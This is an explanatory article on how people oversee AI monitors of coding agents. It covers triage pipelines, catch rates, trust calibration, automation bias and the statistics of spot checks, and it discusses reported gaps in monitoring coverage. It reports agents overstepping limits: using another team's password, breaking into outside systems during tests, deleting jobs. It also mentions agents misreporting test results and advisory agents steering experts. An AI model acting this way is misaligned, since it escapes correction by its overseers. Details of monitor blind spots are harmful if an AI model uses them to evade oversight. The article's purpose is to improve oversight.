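# How a few spot checks can turn human oversight of AI monitors into deference

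## What does an AI monitor do, and what is calibrated reliance on it?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, running commands, opening files and sending messages, sometimes for hours. An AI monitor is a second AI system that reads what the agent did and flags whatever looks harmful. Companies use monitors because their agents produce far more text than their staff could read. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe AI monitors as the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies.

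People, in turn, oversee the monitors. They can investigate only a few of a monitor's cases, and must judge from those how far to trust it on the rest. The simplest way is a spot check, in which a person examines one case or a handful to see whether the monitor got it right. A few good results may be enough to make the person accept whatever the monitor reports from then on. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly on AI monitors. Most of the relevant evidence comes from older automation, such as autopilots and alarm systems, and from the statistics of small samples.

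### One transcript, from the agent to the reviewer

Suppose a software company asks an agent to repair a nightly backup that keeps failing. The agent takes about 300 steps. At step 212 it finds another team's password in a settings file and uses it to get into the storage server, and after that the backup works. The transcript records every command, every reply from the machine and, usually, the reasoning the agent wrote down.

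A monitor then reviews the transcript. Language models are now commonly used for this, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. Suppose this monitor gives each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the company has set the threshold at 70. The borrowed password brings the score to 82, so the monitor flags the transcript, marking it as one that looks harmful. At 60, the monitor would not have flagged it, and probably no person would ever have opened it.

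What happens after a flag depends on the system's design. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) mentions two possibilities, automated safeguards and human review, and a company can combine them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. In a system like that, the human gets involved only after the monitor has acted on its own flag. In the backup example, the monitor only reads and scores, long after the agent has finished.

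Monitors usually raise too many flags for people to read, so a second filter removes some of them. According to a reading of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on the blog rud.is (2026), the company's second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 transcripts a week for people. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes more layers, in this order: probes on the model's internal activity, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and the human response. One-off searches can also filter in stages. When Anthropic searched in 2026 for past security incidents, a first scan cut roughly 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and its model Claude reviewed those.

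In the backup case, the second filter looks up context and finds a ticket (a written work order) that gives the agent access to the storage server. It writes a short summary stating that the agent used another team's password, that a ticket covers the access, and that this is probably harmless. Some filters would drop the case here, but this one sends it to a reviewer, whom we'll call Ruth. Her job is to check cases and, through them, the monitor. She sees the summary first and can open the transcript and the ticket with a click, but she doesn't have to.

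Triage is the whole process of deciding which cases a person will look at and which nobody will. The monitor and the filter have done nearly all of it before Ruth starts work.

### Counting what the monitor gets right

Here are invented numbers for one week at this company.

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Unflagged | 4 | 9,836 | 9,840 |
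| All | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The 4 harmful transcripts without a flag are misses. The 144 flags on harmless transcripts are false alarms. Three ratios describe the rest:

- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are truly harmful: 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%.
- The **catch rate** is the share of truly harmful cases that the monitor flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. The other 20% is the miss rate.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful: 16 of 160, or 10%.

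How often the monitor is right is not a useful measure of how well it works, because harm is so rare. This monitor gives the right verdict on 98.5% of transcripts, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 99.8%.

Precision also depends on how common harmful transcripts are. If the agents produced a tenth as many next week, or 2 in 10,000, the same monitor with the same false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 1%.

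Filtering the monitor's flags can raise the precision of what people see, but it can never raise the catch rate. Suppose the second filter passes on 40 of the 160 flags, and 14 of those 40 are truly harmful. Then 35% of the cases in Ruth's queue are real, which makes the monitor look much better than its 10% precision. But the filter has discarded 2 of the 16 harmful cases that the monitor caught, so the pipeline's catch rate has dropped from 80% to 70%.

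Nobody at the company has this table. People can fill in the top row by reading all 160 flagged transcripts, but the 4 and the 9,836 stay unknown until somebody reads transcripts that the monitor did not flag. The table also leaves out any agent that the monitor never covered, which is one reason monika_j and Hobbhahn treat coverage (do monitors run everywhere that agents do?) as a separate claim from capability (would they detect the harm?).

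### Trust, reliance and calibration

The standard account of how far Ruth should believe this monitor is older than language models. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and trust in machines, and distinguished trust from reliance, which people confuse in everyday speech. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. An agent here can be a person or any piece of automation. Reliance is behaviour, such as Ruth closing a case based on the monitor's output.

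Trust affects how much people rely on a monitor, but so do workload, lack of time and confidence in their own judgment. If Ruth has 200 cases to clear before lunch, she may accept verdicts she does not much trust. If her employer makes her read every transcript in full, she will hardly rely on the monitor, even if she trusts it completely. So how often reviewers agree with a monitor is a poor measure of how much they trust it.

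Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. They give the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of too much trust. Its automated navigation failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mills where some operators trusted the automated controllers too little, rejected them, and lost much of the benefit.

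Lee and See add that trust should have resolution as well as match capability on average, so that a large difference in capability produces a large difference in trust. A reviewer's trust has poor resolution if they trust a monitor that catches 60% of harmful cases about as much as one that catches 95%. Trust should also be specific, reflecting how capable the automation is at the function it is performing and at that moment.

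The functional part matters most for monitors. Suppose that 15 of the 20 harmful transcripts involved misused passwords and 5 involved agents that misreported their test results. The monitor caught 14 of the 15 and 2 of the 5. Its 80% catch rate is an average of 93% on passwords and 40% on test results, and it describes neither. If Ruth relies on the 80% figure, she trusts the monitor slightly too little on passwords and far too much on test results. If all her spot checks happened to be password cases, she will do worse still, because she has seen no evidence of how the monitor handles test results.

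Specificity in time means that trust also adjusts when the system changes. When the company replaces the agent or the model behind the monitor, last month's record may no longer apply, so Ruth should trust the monitor less until there are new results. She might not, because the queue on her screen looks the same as it did the day before.

Calibrated reliance extends this from attitude to behaviour. It means accepting a monitor's verdicts on a given kind of case to the degree that they are right. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, applies Lee and See's terms to lawyers who use AI drafting tools, and reduces calibrated reliance to two measurable rates: how often people accept correct output, and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates are necessary because a reviewer who agrees with everything scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

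The second rate is harder to measure. Williams points out that anyone can check a made-up citation because it is on the page, but the only way to find a precedent that a draft leaves out is to do the work again. A monitor's misses are similarly hidden, but they are easier to estimate. Williams contrasts drafting with the software that sorts documents for a lawsuit, where the set of documents is fixed and people can work out what share of the relevant ones the software found. Triage of transcripts is more like this sorting. Somebody could read every unflagged transcript, so the company can estimate the monitor's misses if it is willing to pay for the reading.

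### Responding to flags and relying on silence

A monitor either flags something or doesn't, and Ruth can respond well to flags but badly to their absence, or the reverse. This distinction comes from research on warning systems. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment from 2001, students looked for a visual signal using an indicator that either warned them or didn't. They adjusted only partly to how good the warnings were, and they kept responding to worthless ones until the end. The results hinted that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, and Meyer (2004) built a general analysis on them in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Meyer calls them compliance, which is acting when a warning comes, and reliance, which is not taking precautions while there is no warning. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, so "relying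 on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's second dimension.

How seriously Ruth takes a flag should depend on the monitor's precision and on the stakes, since a 10% chance of serious harm deserves a proper look. How much she relies on the absence of a flag should depend on the share of unflagged cases that are harmful, which in the table is 4 in 9,840, or about one in 2,460.

Without a monitor, a randomly chosen transcript would have a one in 500 chance of being harmful. For a transcript the monitor hasn't flagged, the chance is one in 2,460. The monitor's contribution is to cut the risk by a factor of about five, which is useful, but the rest of the reassurance comes from the low base rate. If harmful behaviour became more common, the risk in unflagged transcripts would rise with it, even if the monitor stayed the same, and nothing in the queue would show the change.

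Ruth might read every flagged transcript line by line and overturn the false alarms, yet still rely completely on the monitor for the transcripts it doesn't flag. By checking flags, she learns about the monitor's precision but not its catch rate. Conversely, a reviewer worn down by false alarms may only half-read the flagged transcripts while keeping a healthy suspicion of the unflagged ones.

### Complacency, bias and deference

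Researchers use several overlapping terms for relying too much on automation. **Automation complacency** is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. **Automation bias** is following an automated system's advice, or taking its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part, and that they affect experts as well as beginners. The distinction is still useful because complacency concerns how much a person checks, while bias concerns what they decide. Bias can lead people to miss problems the automation did not report (errors of omission) or to act on bad advice (errors of commission).

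**Deference** is accepting the monitor's verdict without examining the evidence in the case. A reviewer can defer even when no evidence contradicts the verdict, and this is the usual case because most of the monitor's verdicts are right. Some writers treat deference as part of automation bias. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a conference paper, describes that bias as users deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available.

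In March, Ruth reviews the backup case. She reads the summary, opens the ticket, sees that it covers the storage server, and agrees that the case is harmless. In June she gets a similar case with a similar summary, and she agrees based on the summary alone. That ticket also happens to be in order. Both verdicts are correct, and the company's log has two identical entries. If the ticket in each case had covered a different server from the one the agent entered, Ruth would have overturned the verdict in March but still agreed in June.

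Leaving the ticket unopened can be reasonable. Suppose the company had drawn an audit sample of password cases, picked by a stated rule so that the result is informative about all such cases, and had found nearly every summary right. Ruth would then have a reason to accept the June summary. She would still be deferring on that one case, but she would have evidence about cases of that kind, and she would go back to opening tickets if the next sample came out worse. Without such a sample, nothing could change her mind, because she doesn't open the ticket and all she knows of the monitor's record is a few cases in March that turned out fine.

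## How much of the monitors' work do people still look at?

Ruth's invented employer sends her 40 of its 10,000 weekly transcripts, or one in 250. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, only OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have published anything about monitors that read transcripts after the fact. At both companies, a much smaller share reaches a person, at most about one transcript in 10,000, and neither has published a test of how well those reviewers do.

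### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

Anthropic gives the most detail. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and its staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) took these numbers for *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* from two Anthropic publications, including its *Risk Report* (2026). They wrote the paper to warn policymakers about how much AI companies now delegate to their own agents. Pistillo and most of the co-authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI monitors.

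AI alone filters the 100,000 flags each week down to 50, and it summarises those. It therefore closes about 1,999 of every 2,000 flags without a person. Most of those are surely false alarms, and nobody could read them all. But if the filter were wrong about one discarded flag in a thousand, about 100 harmful transcripts a week would go unread, twice as many as the reviewers read in total. The reviewers could not detect this from the 50 they see.

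OpenAI's figures, from March 2026, are coarser. Pistillo and colleagues infer from them that people reviewed between 0.001% and 0.01% of the company's internal coding transcripts, or 100 to 1,000 out of every ten million.

Speed matters too, because an agent can keep working until somebody stops it. Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model has just come into use. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. One incident doesn't establish the usual delay, but it shows that stopping an agent can take much longer than flagging it and starting a review.

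Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a surge in flags. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need nearly two years to read them all. That estimate assumes all 5,000 need human review. Anthropic's filters already handle twenty times that many in an ordinary week, so a surge might well lead to heavier filtering instead of a long queue. People would then read an even smaller share of the flags during the week when human review mattered most.

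### Turning counts into a share of all activity

Anthropic does not publish how many transcripts its agents produce, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate the total from the share its monitors flag, which the company reports as one to two in every thousand. If the monitors flag 100,000 transcripts a week, the agents produce between 50 million and 100 million a week. Fifty transcripts would then be between one in a million and one in two million of the total.

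The estimate holds only if the numbers describe the same monitors over the same weeks, although they come from different publications. It also counts a 300-step session the same as a very short one, so if people mostly read long sessions, they see more of the agents' activity than the percentage implies. The estimate applies only to Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

The total itself is uncertain because a monitor can flag only what it reads. If "one to two in every thousand" refers to transcripts that a monitor read, then the 50 to 100 million leaves out everything the monitors skipped, and they skip a lot. The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists how much of each kind of internal traffic they read:

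| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads |
| --- | --- |
| Output with written reasoning, from the common agent software | All |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls with a large possible impact, from the common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A tool call is an action, such as running a command or sending a request to a website. In the first two rows the monitor gets only what the agent wrote, and in the others it also gets the agent's instructions.

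The human share would be even smaller if the skipped traffic were counted. But the estimate covers only dedicated safety review, and leaves out the many things employees see their own agents do in the course of ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues tell policymakers that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity, which is too broad a claim unless "review" means safety review. In that sense it is probably right for Anthropic, because their own estimate is at least a hundred times lower, so the claim could hold even if the estimate had some large errors. The claim has no such margin for error for OpenAI, because the top of the estimated range is 0.01%.

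The sampling rates may matter more than the share of the monitors' work that people review. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. If the sampling picks transcripts at random, a harmful transcript in that traffic has a one in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. With ten harmful transcripts, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 2%.

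In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest incident found was already about three months old by then. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that the company's own systems would ever have caught these cases.

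Even the July search depended on AI to decide what to look at. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as an agentic search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. A search of 481 million transcripts followed and found nothing else as serious.

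Anthropic argues in part that its monitoring would reveal a badly misaligned model. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks how the company can be sure of that when it missed these incidents. The incidents happened in test runs, not everyday internal work, so they are better evidence about what the monitors cover than about how well the monitors judge what they read. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents, so some of the rates in the table have probably changed.

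### Tests of the monitors and tests of the people

Staff at both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts they construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do, and count how many the monitor flags. Outsiders have also tested the monitors. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's pipeline and found several new ones, some of which the company has since fixed.

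The steps after the monitor have received much less attention. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its summarising step or its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the reviewers at either company. They propose planting flaws in agents' work and measuring how many go undetected.

This leaves outsiders without part of the evidence. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. The two rates can differ, as they did at Ruth's company, where the monitor caught 80% of the harmful transcripts but the pipeline as a whole caught only 70%.

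OpenAI offers a different sort of evidence, saying that its monitor flags everything employees have independently reported. This 100% catch rate on employee reports would be a fair estimate of the monitor's overall rate if employees came across harmful transcripts at random. But employees report what they notice, and GovAI objects that the result is weak evidence if they notice only obvious cases, which are presumably also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

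Suppose agents produce 100 harmful transcripts, 30 blatant and 70 subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and 10 of the subtle ones. Employees report 12 transcripts, all blatant. The monitor flagged all 12 of those, but its catch rate across all 100 is 40%. More reports of blatant cases would not help, since a score of 30 out of 30 would reveal just as little about the 70 subtle ones. OpenAI's result does rule out a monitor that misses blatant cases, which is useful to know, but catching those is a minimal requirement.

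Employees also tend to notice harm by its effects. In one case in Anthropic's Risk Report, an employee gave an open-ended task to an agent on a sensitive computing cluster, outside the company's monitoring. That agent started others, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against. If the agent had quietly copied something instead, probably no one would have reported it.

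GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the fraction of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
- the fraction of those that the reviewers then escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks companies to make their synthetic attacks resemble those a misaligned model might carry out, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

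Multiplying the first three gives a rough catch rate for the monitors and reviewers together. If a company monitors 90% of the output, 60% of the attacks in that output reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate 70% of those, then people act on about 38% of all attacks. This assumes that attacks are no more common in the unmonitored 10% than elsewhere, and that reviewers treat a synthetic attack as they would a real one. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents give some reason to doubt the first assumption, since they happened in traffic that it sampled at only 0.2%.

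The closest thing to an outside assessment of Anthropic's monitoring comes from METR. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards, and they considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

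They were reading Anthropic's internal version, which contains examples that the public version leaves out, and those examples made them think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic sensibly withheld some specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data. As a result, a careful reader of the public report will probably trust the monitoring too much.

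Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its monitors without examining the monitors themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, though it redacted nothing.

### Eleven months without a flag

The clearest case of misplaced reliance on a lack of alerts involves people using Anthropic's models, not AI agents. Anthropic has classifiers that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. They act as monitors and can block exchanges as well as flag them. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

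The cause was a single setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting turned off both the blocking and the log of whatever the classifiers would have flagged. An empty log could also have meant that the classifiers were working and had found nothing, and for eleven months nobody noticed that they were off.

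They could have estimated beforehand how many flags to expect in a normal month. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 review everything people had typed during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers out of a model. So the traffic included hundreds of conversations that a classifier for biological weapons might be expected to flag. With an estimate to compare against, a month with no flags would have looked like a fault.

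Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. How reassuring this is depends on Sonnet 5's catch rate, because people read almost only what it had flagged. Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were short, while real help with a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. This argument doesn't depend on Sonnet 5.

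Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in it. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also now considers it more likely that there are other problems of this kind that it does not know about.

### What European law asks of the person at the end

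Even when a person looks at a case, they may not really be the one deciding it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), calls it a mistake to assume that a decision isn't automated just because a human supervises the system. If the human accepts the output mainly because the system produced it, the decision is in effect automated. The paper calls this quasi-automation, a term it takes from the researcher Ben Wagner. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the score.

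By that standard, some of Anthropic's 50 weekly reviews could count as automated too, if the reviewer reads a model's summary and agrees with it. Nobody outside the company can tell how often that happens. Pistillo and colleagues cite a related trial in which AI agents advised experts on research decisions, and each agent was secretly assigned to favour one option. People chose that option 86% of the time. Measuring the agents' influence requires comparing that figure with how often people would have chosen the same option unaided. The trial also tested advice about research, so it is only indirect evidence about people who review flags.

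The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated if people rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and to design their oversight accordingly. Operators need enough time, an interface that makes them think, and real authority to overrule the system. Some hesitate to overrule it because they fear the consequences if it later proves to have been right. The EDPS also says that systems need safeguards to keep them from operating outside their limits, because it is not enough for operators to know those limits.

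Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. It does not specify what share of errors they must catch.

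A monitor that checks a software company's own agents is probably not a high-risk system under the Act. That class covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

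## What does one correct spot check prove?

Suppose Ruth wants to know how often a monitor is wrong. She picks one of its verdicts at random, reads the whole transcript, and finds that the verdict was correct. At the usual 95% confidence level, this check rules out only error rates above 95%. If she checks more verdicts and finds them all correct, that bound falls, but what the checks show about the monitor's ability to catch harm depends more on which verdicts she checks than on how many.

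### The bound after a run of clean checks

Write p for the monitor's error rate, meaning the share of wrong verdicts among those Ruth draws from. One check comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is high, a long clean run takes remarkable luck. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce such luck less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95% upper bound, U, which solves

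(1 − U)^k = 0.05

so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/k). *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) has the same short proof, for software that reads financial documents.

With k = 1, U is 95%. A monitor that was wrong 94 times in 100 would still pass a single check 6% of the time, which is above the 5% cutoff for ruling it out. The "95%" in the bound's name describes how reliable the method is over many uses, not the probability that this monitor's error rate is below U. That probability would also depend on what Ruth knew beforehand.

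| Clean checks (k) | Exact upper bound | 3/k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The last column uses a shortcut: U is close to 3/k when k is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors know this as the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about records with no bad outcomes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with a procedure, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients.

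The formula also gives the number of clean checks a claim requires. Ruth would need 2,995 to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out an example in which people check an AI's drafts, and checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of the drafts have a defect. It takes 352 clean drafts to show that the defect rate is below that threshold, and the result holds only for that kind of task.

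All of this assumes that Ruth's reading is right. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors who had 90 minutes per transcript did only slightly better than chance at telling sabotaged work from honest work. If Ruth recognised only half of the monitor's errors, a check would look clean with probability 1 − p/2, which is never below 50%. One clean check would then not rule out even a monitor that is always wrong. For long runs of clean checks, the bound would be twice as high as in the table.

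### What one check does to a prior belief

The bound leaves out anything Ruth knew before the check. Bayesian statistics includes it as a prior, a set of weights on all the accuracies the monitor might have, and each new result changes the weights. Suppose Ruth starts with no idea and gives every accuracy from 0 to 100% the same weight. Her expected accuracy is then 1/2. A monitor with accuracy a passes a check with probability a, so after one clean check she multiplies the weight on each value by a. The new weights follow the curve 2a (the 2 makes them add up to one), and their mean is

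∫₀¹ a · 2a da = 2/3.

After k clean checks, the expected accuracy is (k + 1)/(k + 2), so the first check adds 17 percentage points and the tenth adds less than one. Ruth should update this way if she starts from that prior, though people may not do so in practice.

Most of that first jump comes from the prior, which gives 5% and 95% accuracy equal odds, as hardly anyone who installs a monitor would. If Ruth's earlier experience counts as much as ten checks, eight of them clean, one more clean check raises the accuracy she expects of the monitor only from 80% to 82%.

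The choice of prior matters most when nobody has seen an error yet, according to Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Statisticians consider several priors neutral, but after ten trials without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of these priors they use.

Winkler and colleagues prefer to base the prior on real information. In their example, radiologists start using a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, and none of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior based on that record lowers the upper limit to 0.11%.

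Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound in later calculations just because it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If her doctors had used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate, they would have given her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues used the best estimate of that rate and put her chance at 5.3%. Reviewers could make the same mistake with a monitor. If they overestimate its false-alarm rate, they will take the next flag less seriously than they should.

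### A million transcripts

So far, every verdict has counted the same, but misses are so rare that a random check almost never finds one. Here are invented numbers for a company much larger than Ruth's.

| | Truly harmful | Harmless | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 40 | 998,960 | 999,000 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor has a catch rate of 60% and a precision of 6%. If a reviewer draws one unflagged transcript at random, it will be harmless 99.996% of the time. If a program that flags 1,000 transcripts at random replaced the monitor, it would catch an average of 0.1 harmful transcripts, and a random unflagged transcript would still be harmless 99.990% of the time.

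Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. Here the ratio is 1.00006. If the reviewer began by thinking the monitor and the lottery equally likely, the clean check would raise the probability of the monitor from 50% to 50.0015%. Doubling the odds would take about 11,600 clean checks.

A confirmed flag is much stronger evidence. A randomly chosen flag is right 6% of the time if it comes from the monitor and 0.01% of the time if it comes from the lottery, a ratio of 600. One confirmed flag would raise the same reviewer's confidence in the monitor from 50% to 99.8%.

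A monitor can beat a lottery, though, and still miss most of the harmful transcripts. Suppose a second monitor raises 100 flags, of which 6 are right. Its precision is also 6%, so a reviewer would find its flags correct just as often, but it catches only a tenth as many harmful transcripts. The company could at least notice that there were fewer flags. Now suppose the first monitor again raises 1,000 flags, 60 of them right, in a month when the agents produced 1,000 harmful transcripts instead of 100. Its catch rate has fallen from 60% to 6%, and a reviewer could read all 1,000 flags without finding any sign of the drop.

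To see the difference, somebody has to read unflagged transcripts. Once the company knows that 60 flags are right, clean random checks of the other 999,000 transcripts limit how many harmful ones the monitor can have missed:

| Clean checks of unflagged transcripts | Upper bound on the harmful share | Most misses | Lowest catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 29,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 6% |
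| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 38% |
| 75,000 | 0.004% | 40 | 60% |

So it takes about 75,000 clean checks to bound harm among the unflagged cases at 1 in 25,000. At 50 transcripts a week, the number Anthropic's staff read, that would take almost 29 years. The attempt would probably fail anyway. In the example, about 1 in 25,000 unflagged transcripts is harmful, so a random sample of 75,000 would contain about three harmful ones, and the chance of finding none is under 5%. A company can expect that many clean checks in a row only if the true rate of harm among its unflagged transcripts is considerably lower than 1 in 25,000.

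Small samples do work for common faults. If half the summaries in Ruth's queue were wrong, she would have only a 3% chance of five clean checks in a row. Clean results are weaker evidence when faults are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much weaker, using a test of 520 prompts in which a model gives no harmful answer. That result multiplies the odds that the model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3.

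Kaur also shows that one well-chosen test can be as informative as thousands of ordinary ones if good and bad systems perform very differently on it. If a bad system fails the test 90% of the time and a good one fails it 10% of the time, passing it once is as informative as passing about 4,400 prompts of the rarer sort.

Anthropic could have used such a test during the eleven months when its biological-weapons classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. One check on the first day would probably have exposed the fault, because disabled classifiers could not have flagged a blatant test case that working ones would almost certainly have caught. A pass, though, would have shown little about subtler cases.

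### Why checking only flags makes the catch rate look too high

Reviewers mostly read flagged cases, because those are the ones that reach them. If the company in the example calculates its catch rate from the transcripts its reviewers have read, it will count 60 harmful ones, all flagged, and get 100%. Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients with a positive test get the decisive examination. Begg and Greenes analysed it in 1983, and it is now called verification bias.

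*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the scan's catch rate is about 57%.

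Begg and Greenes proposed this scaling up as a correction. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that it assumes the test result alone determined who had the decisive examination. If that is true, precision needs no correction, because the flagged cases people checked are typical of all flagged cases. If something else also influenced the choice, precision can be wrong too. For example, a reviewer who opens only the flags that look serious will probably find that more than 6% of them are right.

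Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* lists several surveys of medical studies. One found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies, and another found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

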